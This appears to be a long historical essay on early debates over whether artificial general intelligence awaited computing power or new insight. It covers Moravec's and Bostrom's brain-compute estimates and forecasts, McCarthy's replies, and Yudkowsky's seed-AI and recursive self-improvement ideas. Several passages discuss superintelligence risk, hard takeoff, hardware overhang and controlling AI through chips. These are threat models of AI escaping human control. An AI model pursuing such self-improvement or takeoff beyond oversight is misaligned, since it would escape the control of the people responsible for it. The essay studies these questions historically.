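# Computing Power or Insight: What Early Writers on AI Risk Thought General AI Was Waiting For

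## What were the two views, and why did the difference matter?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do the range of mental work people can. In the 1990s a small number of scientists, philosophers and enthusiasts began to argue in detail about when someone would build one. They cared about the date because they expected superintelligence to follow. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined this as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, from science to social skills. Several came to think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone. They disagreed about what was still needed to build the first AGI.

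Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the field was waiting for faster computers. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of a book on robots, Moravec (1998) described the arrival of intelligent machines as "paced by the growth of computing power". Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that worked on risks from AI, took the opposite view. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and that better chips alone would not solve it.

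Moravec held the compute-centric view, that the arrival of AGI depends mainly on when enough computing power is available. The Institute held the insight-centric view, that it depends mainly on when people understand how to build a mind, so nobody can predict the date from hardware trends.

In this early debate, computing power, or compute, usually meant a rate, measured in basic computer operations per second (ops). A personal computer of 1997 managed a little over 100 million. When the writers discussed the growth of computing power, they had Moore's law in mind. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years. Writers on AI mostly used the term more loosely to mean that the computing power a fixed sum of money buys grows exponentially, as Bostrom spelled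 out. In ten years it grows about a hundredfold if it doubles every 18 months, and about a thousandfold if it doubles every year.

"Insight" here means knowing which algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that a program carries out, would together produce a mind. Unlike computing power, insight has no unit of measurement. People can say that they know more than they did ten years ago, but not how much more or how much is left to learn.

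### Who was arguing, and where

Much of the early argument happened outside universities, on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom announced the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism* there on 23 March 1998, in a message titled *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998) that included the abstract of a paper by Moravec. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who also posted there, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

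Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist by training, worked there with him. The economist Robin Hanson was a research associate there and Yudkowsky's most persistent opponent on the speed of AI progress. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges in a book. The camps exchanged ideas. Bostrom thanked Hanson and Sandberg for comments on the 1998 paper, and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute wrote with Sandberg about what would happen if software turned out to be the obstacle.

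### Two lines that cross

Both views fit on one graph, with years along the bottom and operations per second up the side. One line shows the computing power available to a project, which rises over time. The computing power that AGI would need, given the best methods known at the time, is a second line that falls, because people who know more about building minds can build one with less computing power. AGI becomes possible in the year the lines cross.

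In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with an invented Moravec of 1988, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that the timing of AGI depends on the compute available over time, how fast knowledge of algorithms and cognition grows, and how much compute AGI would take at each level of knowledge. Forecasters could extrapolate the available compute from a graph, but they had no good measure of the growth of knowledge and knew almost nothing about how knowledge affects the compute required. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) had described the same trade-off starting from the hardware. Researchers need a minimum of understanding for any given hardware, and that minimum drops as hardware improves. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it had no understanding at all and produced human minds through an enormous amount of trial and error.

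An example with invented numbers shows how much the falling line matters. Suppose that AGI would need 10^20 ops with today's methods, and that the best available machine delivers 10^14. The gap is a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months and methods don't improve, the lines cross in 30 years.

Now let research help. If better methods halve the requirement every year, they close one more doubling a year. Together hardware and research close one and two thirds, and the lines cross in about 12 years. If research takes three years to halve the requirement, the two together close exactly one doubling a year, and the crossing comes in about 20. In general, with a requirement *R* and available compute *A* at the start, a hardware doubling time *h* and a halving time *s* for the requirement,

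$$\text{years to crossing} = \frac{\log_2(R/A)}{1/h + 1/s}$$

The starting requirement is also a guess. If it is 10^17 instead of 10^20, the two answers become 6 and 10 years; if it is 10^23, they become 18 and 30. The same hardware forecast, even if perfectly accurate, is therefore compatible with AGI in 6 years or in 30, so the hardware trend alone can't be used to set a date.

The falling line also need not be smooth, and this is where the two views diverge. Suppose that for decades nobody knows a method that would work on an affordable machine, and then someone finds one that needs only 10^13 ops. The date of AGI then depends on the date of the discovery, and the slope of the hardware line hardly matters. This is roughly how the Singularity Institute pictured it. The compute-centric view is right only if people find the necessary ideas fairly soon after the hardware is powerful enough.

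Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the argument that depends on this assumption. According to the argument, hardware trends will deliver cheap processing power beyond that of the human brain within several decades. If such power were cheap, programmers would probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. People on both sides could accept the premise about hardware, but they disagreed about the two decades allowed for software. Sandberg's blog summary of the same talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), allowed thirty years instead, and hardware trends could not show which figure was better.

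Moravec's experience in robotics gave him a reason to expect the ideas on time. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he argued that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. One of his examples is programs that read printed text. On computers of about 10 million instructions per second, programmers built the detectors for parts of letters by hand. Once machines passed 100 million, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. On this account, slow machines hold researchers back more than a lack of cleverness does. The pattern is real, but it is a correlation, and knowledge was growing over the same years. Sandberg thought the link between hardware and performance was weak in many areas, though not absent, and that better software had often brought the bigger improvements.

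### What followed from each view

The dispute had practical consequences for anyone worried about superintelligence. The table sets out what each view implies in its pure form.

| | If computing power sets the date | If insight sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| Can people forecast AGI? | Roughly, from hardware trends | Hardly; the idea could come soon or take generations |
| How much warning? | Years, as machines improve along with their hardware | Perhaps none |
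| Who could build it first? | A rich project with one of the largest computers | Possibly a small group with the right idea |
| How fast is takeoff? | Slow at first, at the pace of new hardware | Fast, because hardware is already plentiful |
| What to restrict or study? | Large computers and the supply of chips | How to give an AI safe goals, before anyone has the idea |

The compute-centric view is attractive to a forecaster because, when computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in estimating what a brain does has a limited effect on the forecast. If the estimate is ten times too low, hardware makes up the difference in a little over three doublings. Bostrom pointed out that a tenfold increase in the high estimate for the brain would delay adequate hardware by only three to five years. Errors about a missing idea are not limited in this way, so the Singularity Institute declined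 to give a date. Yudkowsky and colleagues had little confidence that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, but did not think they could rule it out. The insight-centric view does not imply that AGI is far off, because someone who thinks a single discovery is missing has to allow that it could come next year.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes days to months, and slow if it takes years or more. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described a "hard takeoff" of perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious precursors, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about one. Sandberg explained why the speed should depend on what had been holding AGI back. If hardware was the limit, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its builders can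 afford, and they cannot run many copies until they get more. If they wait for chips that double in speed every 18 months, it will take four and a half years for their AI to think eight times as fast, which gives other people time to notice. If software was the limit, hardware will already have improved beyond what a human-level AI needs (a "hardware overhang"), and the builders can run many copies, or very fast ones, straight away.

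The row about who builds AGI is a simplification, because even if computing power sets the date, the number of groups able to build AGI also depends on whether anyone is willing to pay early. Sandberg's reasoning leads to a rich project on a giant machine. Moravec, the clearest proponent of the hardware view, thought the owners of supercomputers would keep them for physical simulations, since human minds were already abundant, so AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable". If he was right, human-level machines would come when the hardware was cheap, and a great many groups could then afford to try.

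The difference mattered for policy because it affected whether governments had anything they could control. A government can find and count very large computers. Yudkowsky granted that rules might control a small set of extremely expensive machines, but doubted that they would prevent AI for good, because laptops eventually match the power of earlier supercomputers. He thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, which need scarce plutonium or enriched uranium, because computers are everywhere and only a lack of knowledge was keeping the world out of danger. Yudkowsky and colleagues also thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce, given how much countries and companies stood to gain from AI. They focused on what they called Friendly AI, which meant research on how to build a system with benevolent motives that stay stable while it rewrites itself. Such research takes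 years, and they thought hardware trends could not show them when to begin.

Chip controls could still appeal to someone who thought insight was the bottleneck. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as one way to keep a late discovery from arriving when there was plenty of spare computing power, and then asked who would want to slow it.

The two views also implied different prospects for checking that an AI is safe. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, asked whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as in physics, or are a collection of special-case tricks. If there are simple principles, AGI would probably come through a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning and a fairly sudden rise past the human level, but people might understand the design well enough to demonstrate that it is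 safe. If there are none, progress should be gradual, but the result would be a black box too complicated for safety proofs. The three researchers thought the evidence weakly favoured simple principles, and called it extremely preliminary.

### Most writers held mixtures

Hardly anyone held either view in its pure form. Moravec credited the rise of chess computers to "a handful of good ideas" as well as to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could search. Bostrom is remembered for estimating the brain's computing power, but much of his 1998 paper is about software. It also forecasts insight, suggesting that neuroscience might supply the basic principles in about fifteen years, though he called this a wild guess. Yudkowsky, who stressed insight, thought hardware could be traded off against understanding, which implies that enough computing power could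 make up for a good deal of ignorance. He regarded this as a danger, because faster machines make it easier to build an AI that works but don't obviously help make it safe.

Salamon and colleagues quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". He wanted the Manhattan Project to come after the breakthroughs.

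## How did Moravec and Bostrom turn estimates of the brain into dates?

McCarthy was Moravec's adviser at Stanford in the 1970s, and the two disagreed about whether AI needed faster computers. Moravec (2004) writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing machines were fast enough for human-level AI and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec was working on stereoscopic vision, which gets depth from a pair of images, and the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time. So he tried to estimate how much computing power a brain has and when people could build a machine with as much.

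Bostrom later repeated this calculation with other inputs. In the picture of two crossing lines, it keeps the computing requirement flat at the level of the brain, however much researchers learn. The wait is the hardware's doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between a present-day machine and the brain. The brain is a reasonable place to fix the requirement because it is the one working example of general intelligence.

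### A million times too slow

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time. He assumed that each thin layer of nerve cells applies one simple operation to the image, such as picking out edges, and that the visual part of the brain has about a thousand such layers. The eye handles about ten images a second, so the system would perform 10,000 of these operations a second, each on an image of a million points. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one such operation, so matching human vision alone would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He cut this to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. As a second estimate, he treated the brain as 40 billion switches, each able to flip a thousand times a second, and calculated that it could change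 state about a million times faster than the PDP-10.

The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected a thousandfold fall over the next ten, because manufacturers were about to put cheap processors into stoves, sewing machines and cars. On that assumption, a million dollars would buy as much computing power as a human brain has by about 1986.

Moravec thought fast hardware would help people find good ideas, not replace them. He compared AI with heavier-than-air flight. An engineer with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect design to get an aeroplane off the ground, but with a strong engine even a bad design will fly, and the engineer can then improve it by flying it. Researchers with fast machines could likewise try crude methods that were too slow to run on a PDP-10, compare the results and refine the best methods.

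McCarthy replied within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the increase Moravec had asked for. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and McCarthy called this simply false. By Moravec's own figures, a full analysis of one picture took a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, so a PDP-10 could finish it in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and a newer model in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that if he lacked only speed, he should have been able to show a program that could see, even if very slowly.

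This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that only speed is missing. It is weaker against the flight analogy, because a researcher who waits two days for each picture can't try many programs. McCarthy partly conceded this when he wrote that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

### The retina

By the mid-1980s Moravec had a better method. He looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose function programmers could already reproduce, measured how much computing power that took, and scaled the figure up to the whole brain. He chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did similar work.

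Moravec's 1998 version of the estimate starts from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Each fibre signals differences of light in one small patch of the image, so the retina detects edges or motion about a million times per image, and it processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.

$$10^6 \text{ detections} \times 100 \text{ instructions} \times 10 \text{ per second} = 10^9 \text{ ops} = 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS}$$

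(One MIPS is a million instructions per second.) The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, roughly 100,000 times that of the retina. If all nervous tissue does the same amount of computing per cubic centimetre, the brain is worth

$$10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ ops} = 100 \text{ million MIPS}$$

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead, and got 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

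Most of the uncertainty is in that last multiplication. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which printed readers' objections with Moravec's answers, Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat, repetitive and highly optimised, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing in the same space. He would also have scaled up from the retina by number of neurons. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, which would lower the estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13 ops. (Sandberg mistakenly wrote that this correction would raise it.) His own rough calculation, based on the links between groups of about 100 neurons in the cortex, came to 10^16 ops.

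Moravec justified using volume to scale up from the retina to the whole brain by arguing that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, with the same materials and energy, so it should maximise the computing done per unit of volume. He admitted that 10^14 could be too high, because vision matters so much to survival that the retina may be better optimised than most of the brain. It could also be too low, because the retina has to be thin and transparent, and evolution may have found better designs in parts of the brain without that constraint. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he called this scaling a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better emerged.

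Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers need about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was doing the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and took the near-equal match as support for his estimate. The check is weak because nobody had an independent measure of that fraction. A fraction of 1/300 would be just as plausible, and would imply a brain ten times as powerful.

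Moravec's estimate of 10^14 ops also depends on very efficient software. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows 1,000 instructions per second for each, which Moravec said was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure applies to programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons achieves without simulating them one by one. Programmers could write such a program for the retina because they knew what the retina computes, but they didn't know this for most of the brain. So 10^14 ops would be enough if programmers understood the whole brain as well as they understood edge detection. Yudkowsky later rejected this approach, arguing that a machine need not use computing power the way a brain does.

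### A supercomputer or a $1,000 machine

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass the brain within a decade. But he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, say when the hardware cost $1,000, so he did not base their date on supercomputers. A personal computer of 1997 could do a little over 100 MIPS and had to become about a million times faster to match the brain, which takes 20 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, that would happen by 2017, and at one every 18 months, by 2027. He wrote that the machines would appear in the 2020s.

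| Moravec's forecast | Power of the brain | Method | When, and at what price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 ops | Counting switching operations | In about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| 1988 | 10^13 ops | Retina, scaled by neurons | Before 2010 for $10 million; by 2030 for $1,000 |
| 1998 | 10^14 ops | Retina, scaled by volume | In the 2020s, for $1,000 |

Moravec's first forecast depended on a national effort like the Apollo programme, which never happened. Between 1988 and 1998 he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but his date for a cheap machine that could match it got no later, because computing prices had fallen faster than he had expected.

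These dates are all for hardware, and Moravec was less definite about the programs. In a 1998 reply to readers, he said he was working patiently towards "AI around 2020". In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with brains of 10^14 ops to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after the hardware became cheap.

Moravec thought engineers would find the programs because evolution already had. Natural selection produced human intelligence in small steps, each useful in itself, and he estimated that this took no more than 10^18 lives, including failures. Engineers can search too, and can sometimes check how biology solved a problem, so he expected them to do the same in about four decades, reaching the competence of a lizard by 2010. He also thought that most of the content would come from learning, because the human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few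 to specify the wiring of 100 billion neurons. He imagined factories where large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the learning once and copy the result into every robot. However, he based his dates on the computing power needed to run a mind, and did not account for the larger computers that would do the learning.

### Bostrom's two bounds

Bostrom made his upper estimate by counting signals. He took 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses (connections) each, an average of 100 signals per second along each synapse, and 5 bits per signal.

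$$10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^3) \times 10^2 \times 5 = 2.5 \times 10^{17}$$

Bostrom counted each bit as one operation, which gave 10^17 ops. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain often makes large pools of neurons fire together to get a signal through the noise, and a computer could do without the duplicates. For the lower bound he used Moravec's 10^14. He saw no reason to think that the retina has more of this redundancy than the cortex. He also thought speed would be a harder requirement to meet than memory.

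Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. The table shows the extrapolation for doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 12 months | At 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops | 6.1 | Start of 2004 | Early 2007 | 2004–2008 |
| 10^17 ops | 16.0 | End of 2013 | End of 2021 | 2015–2024 |
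| 2.5 × 10^17 ops | 17.3 | Spring 2015 | End of 2023 | (same target, unrounded) |

His lower dates match the calculation to within about a year. The upper dates fit the unrounded product, so he presumably used that figure.

Bostrom and Moravec both used 10^14 operations per second, but Bostrom expected computers to reach it in 2004–2008 and Moravec in the 2020s. The dates differ only because Bostrom considered the fastest supercomputer and Moravec a personal computer. In 1997 the fastest supercomputer was about 15,000 times as powerful as a personal computer, a gap of nearly 14 doublings, while the thousandfold disagreement about the brain amounts to only ten. The date therefore depended more on how much someone would pay for the first humanlike machine than on what either man knew about the brain. Bostrom allowed for this by adding up to ten years for AI researchers to get machines as powerful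 as the fastest ones, which extends the upper end of his range to about 2034.

He also doubted that Moore's law could predict much beyond about 2012, so his upper dates fall outside the period for which he trusted the trend. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) used a more cautious doubling time of two years and still predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^17 ops before 2019. That date holds only if the doublings start from Blue Gene, a machine IBM had promised for about 2005 at more than 10^15 ops. Starting from the 10^13 ops of the best machine in 2000, two-year doublings don't reach 10^17 until about 2026. He added that the exact numbers did not matter much, since the hardware would almost certainly exist well before 2050.

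### His argument about software

Bostrom gave software more attention than most hardware forecasters did. He did not expect much from projects such as CYC, in which a team had spent more than a decade entering facts and rules by hand. He wanted a machine that would learn as a child does, which would require fast hardware, a stream of sights and sounds, the right learning rules, and a suitable initial structure. Cameras and microphones already provided the sights and sounds, but the learning rules and the initial structure were open problems.

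Researchers usually trained artificial neural networks with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in a network's output and adjusts each connection to reduce that error. Bostrom thought that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, because training time rose steeply with size. It also needed detailed feedback on every output, and he could not see where that would come from outside a few specialised tasks. Backpropagation later succeeded on a vast scale, so he was wrong about its prospects. He saw more promise in Hebbian learning, which does not need such feedback, though he thought the brain must supplement it with other rules. He believed that there might be as few as two or three rules in all, and that researchers were not far from knowing them.

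Bostrom thought the evidence suggested that a general learning mechanism builds most of the adult brain's specialised parts from experience. He had worried that each human ability might instead depend on its own complicated inborn wiring, which programmers would then have to copy in enormous detail. When Sur and colleagues replaced the normal input to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' cortex with input from the eyes, the region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille by touch. When a child loses part of the cortex early in life, other parts often take over its work. The cortex also looks much the same across regions, and even across species.

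The obvious objection is that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people but no abstract language. Bostrom answered that a fairly simple difference could explain this, perhaps a change in a few basic parameters, since human ancestors surpassed other apes too quickly for evolution to have added much specific content. He also admitted that some older brain regions can't be replaced; people who lose the hippocampus, for example, can no longer learn new facts.

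He concluded from this that neuroscience had to supply rather little information, which is why he could hope to have it by 2012. He pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years before he wrote. The ferret experiment is good evidence that the cortex runs some general procedure, but it doesn't help much with the date, because a short procedure can still take a long time to find.

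### What the postscripts record

Bostrom updated the paper with four postscripts. In August 2000 he thought hardware was running somewhat ahead of schedule, and noted that software progress was harder to quantify. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. This was about a quarter of what IBM had planned for Blue Gene, but more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. A separate estimate based on hearing agreed with Moravec's. Bostrom also noted in the October 2005 postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

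This did not refute his forecast, since he had never expected AI to arrive as soon as a supercomputer passed the lower bound. AI researchers did not have access to Blue Gene/L, and no one could yet write the efficient programs that the lower bound assumes. But the forecast was hard to test. It allowed a thousandfold range for the brain's computing power and ten years for researchers to get access to the hardware, so almost nothing that happened before the 2030s could have counted against it.

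Bostrom's 2005 postscript also shows how much the estimate depends on the level of detail simulated. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland planned to simulate 10,000 neurons, with much of their biology, on a machine that performed 2.28 × 10^13 operations per second. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 for a whole brain. His own count of 10^11 neurons would give ten times that, which is a million times Moravec's figure. He treated the computing power needed for such a simulation as an upper bound on what intelligence requires.

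In March 2008 Bostrom explained that he had set out the case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the century, and that someone could also make a case against it. All things considered, he thought there was less than a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2033.

Later estimates stayed inside his range. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to do tasks as well as the brain. In *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), AI Impacts asked instead when a machine would match the brain at the hourly cost of a human worker, and put the chance that this had already happened at 30%. It took this as some evidence against hardware being so important, but also thought human-level AI was likely to come sooner than one would otherwise expect.

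The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, made the same calculation with 10^11 neurons, 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, between Moravec's figure and Bostrom's. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, although elsewhere in the essay he says personal computers will reach it around 2020. He assumed that from 2000 on, computers would mostly do neural-network calculations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, and he estimated that this brought the date forward by about six years. He also assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking. Like Bostrom, he called the hardware necessary but not sufficient, and he expected to get the software by scanning brains and copying their design. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier,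 quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, he predicted the hardware for 2020 and the software for around 2030.

### Why had AI stalled?

Anyone who made these forecasts in the 1990s had to explain why decades of faster computers had brought so little AI. Moravec answered that AI researchers had not had faster computers. In his book chapter, he wrote that they worked on machines that cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, but could afford only $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s, and $10,000 by the end of that decade. Budgets per machine fell about as fast as the price of computing, so from 1960 to 1990 a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brain of an insect. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer could run at that speed, and researchers had no need for cheaper machines. The power available to them then doubled every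 year, reaching about 500 MIPS in 1998, and programs began to recognise speech, while robots drove across the country.

Bostrom adopted this account. He wrote that the machines of the 1970s had about as much computing power as insects and achieved about the same level of intelligence. He argued that the AI project of that time could not have succeeded whatever the programmers did, so its failure was no argument against AI in the future.

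If the hardware was too weak for any approach to work, AI's past failure doesn't show that the ideas were bad, but it doesn't show that they were good either. Bostrom went a step too far when he wrote that, with human-equivalent hardware in sight, "the cause of AI's past failure" would no longer be present. Weak hardware was enough to explain the failure, but he hadn't ruled out that the ideas were also inadequate, in which case better hardware alone would not be enough.

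To turn his explanation into a forecast, Moravec needed evidence that AI improves when hardware does. He pointed to AI's recovery in the 1990s and to chess, one of the few fields that had used the largest machines all along and the one in which computers had reached the top. Hanson raised two objections. The first was that these examples were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech, handwriting and image analysis because they thought processor speed was the limit there. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knows, so progress in the first group is weak evidence about the second.

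Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to build intelligence from the conscious surface of thought, when most of it is unconscious and needs teraops of speech and vision-like processing along with terabytes of knowledge. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that the belief that existing hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning but was preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up gathering the terabytes of knowledge, and Moravec did not answer directly.

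Hanson's other objection was about whose computer determines how fast AI advances. If the typical researcher's computer does, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If the best computer that any researcher has does, Moravec needed figures for the best machines, but he had given figures for typical ones. Moravec answered partly from experience. Some AI laboratories had owned a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors, but in 1992 he could never get more than about 40 MIPS out of one for his robot program, while his desktop workstation gave him 20.

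Moravec also modelled the trade-off between researchers and hardware. A thousand researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer that doubles in power every year for the same money, reach 10^8 MIPS in year 20. If their funder sacks half of them and spends the money on hardware for the rest, they get there in year 19. Ten researchers with $10-million machines get there in year 14. But Moravec thought that many discoveries depend on luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he did not believe ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

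This conceded a good deal, because if ten people with adequate hardware would fail for lack of discoveries, the date depends on the rate of discovery as well as on the hardware. Hanson replied that the model needed a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers make on machines of a given speed, and an estimate of how many trials AI requires, but nobody had either. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 teraops, but maintained that "under current circumstances" computing power determined the pace of progress.

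Another commentator, the Polish computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, offered the Fifth Generation project as a counterexample. The project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but little came of it. Duch wrote that an intelligent machine needed both speed and the proper structure.

McCarthy was never persuaded that general AI was waiting for computing power. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) took even the success of chess programs as a sign of ignorance, because when a program needs vast amounts of computation to match a person, its designers have not understood how the person does it. He thought that the computers of thirty years earlier, which Moravec had called a million times too slow, were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He wrote that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas,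 so nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive.

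## Why did Yudkowsky think that insight, not hardware, was missing?

Yudkowsky was a teenager when he came to a view similar to that of McCarthy, who had concluded after decades of experience that computers were already fast enough. Yudkowsky started from the hardware trend. In his web essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which he began in 1996, he reasoned from computers that double in speed about every two years. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than human.

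Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, quoted the main calculation on the Extropians list. In this calculation, computers improve at the usual rate until they match humans in about 2035. From then on, some of the researchers who design faster computers are computers themselves, so when their speed doubles, their research goes twice as fast. Each doubling takes them two years of thinking, which is two calendar years the first time, one year the next, then six months, and so on.

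$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

In Yudkowsky's essay, computing power becomes infinite four years after computers match humans. A later version moved the starting date from 2035 to 2021. At one doubling every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, so Yudkowsky's assumptions about brains and computers changed by a factor of 128.

Yudkowsky did not defend this calculation when Hanson questioned whether hardware progress speeds up in proportion to the thinking that goes into it, although the passage alone would place him in the compute-centric camp. Less than three hours later, Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that the passage was an illustration of explosive growth, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He saw no justification for assuming that the doubling time would hold forever, or that AIs would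 have exactly human abilities. The calculation also ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in intelligence beyond speed. He kept it as a minimum case, to show that even someone who expected only faster minds would have to accept that the past pace of human progress is no guide once those minds do the research.

### Five years and a Manhattan Project

Yudkowsky expected a superhuman AI because he thought he could build one. In the same message, he wrote at 19 that he could do it within five years if he had computing power equivalent to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. With substantially less computing power, using a large part of the Internet of 1998, he thought it would probably take ten years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He concluded that existing resources would be enough even if every other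 field stopped making progress.

This means the two lines on the graph had already crossed. Yudkowsky reached this conclusion by assuming that he knew, or could soon work out, how to make do with existing machines, not by making a low estimate of the brain's computing power. McCarthy's recipe for AI called for the great physicists first and the Manhattan Project afterwards, and Yudkowsky considered himself ready for the second stage. In 1998 he thought the field lacked the necessary ideas, but he did not think he lacked them himself, though he allowed that other people might also be able to do it.

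Yudkowsky had little basis for the five-year figure. That November Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, asked how Yudkowsky would build such an AI for a sum starting at about a billion dollars, and on what schedule. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Technology evolves, ergo automation evolves, until...*, called his number a "Pure Intuitive figure", based on how many programmers and how much time he thought he would need for the design in his long web document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Other people could check and correct the quantities behind Bostrom's dates, but they had no way to check Yudkowsky's estimate, and nobody funded a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to test it.

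### How much computing power does a seed AI need?

Yudkowsky planned to build what he called a seed AI, a program that starts out much less able than a human but can improve its own design. He treated hardware as a serious constraint on this plan. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) uses three quantities. Power is the computing power available to the program, efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power, and intelligence is the result. A more intelligent program is better at rewriting its own code, so a gain in intelligence raises efficiency, which raises intelligence again.

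A simple model shows why he cared so much about design. Suppose that each gain leads to a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the gains shrink and add up to

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

times the original one. A program with *r* = 0.5 therefore ends up with twice its first improvement and stops. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else limits them, such as the hardware.

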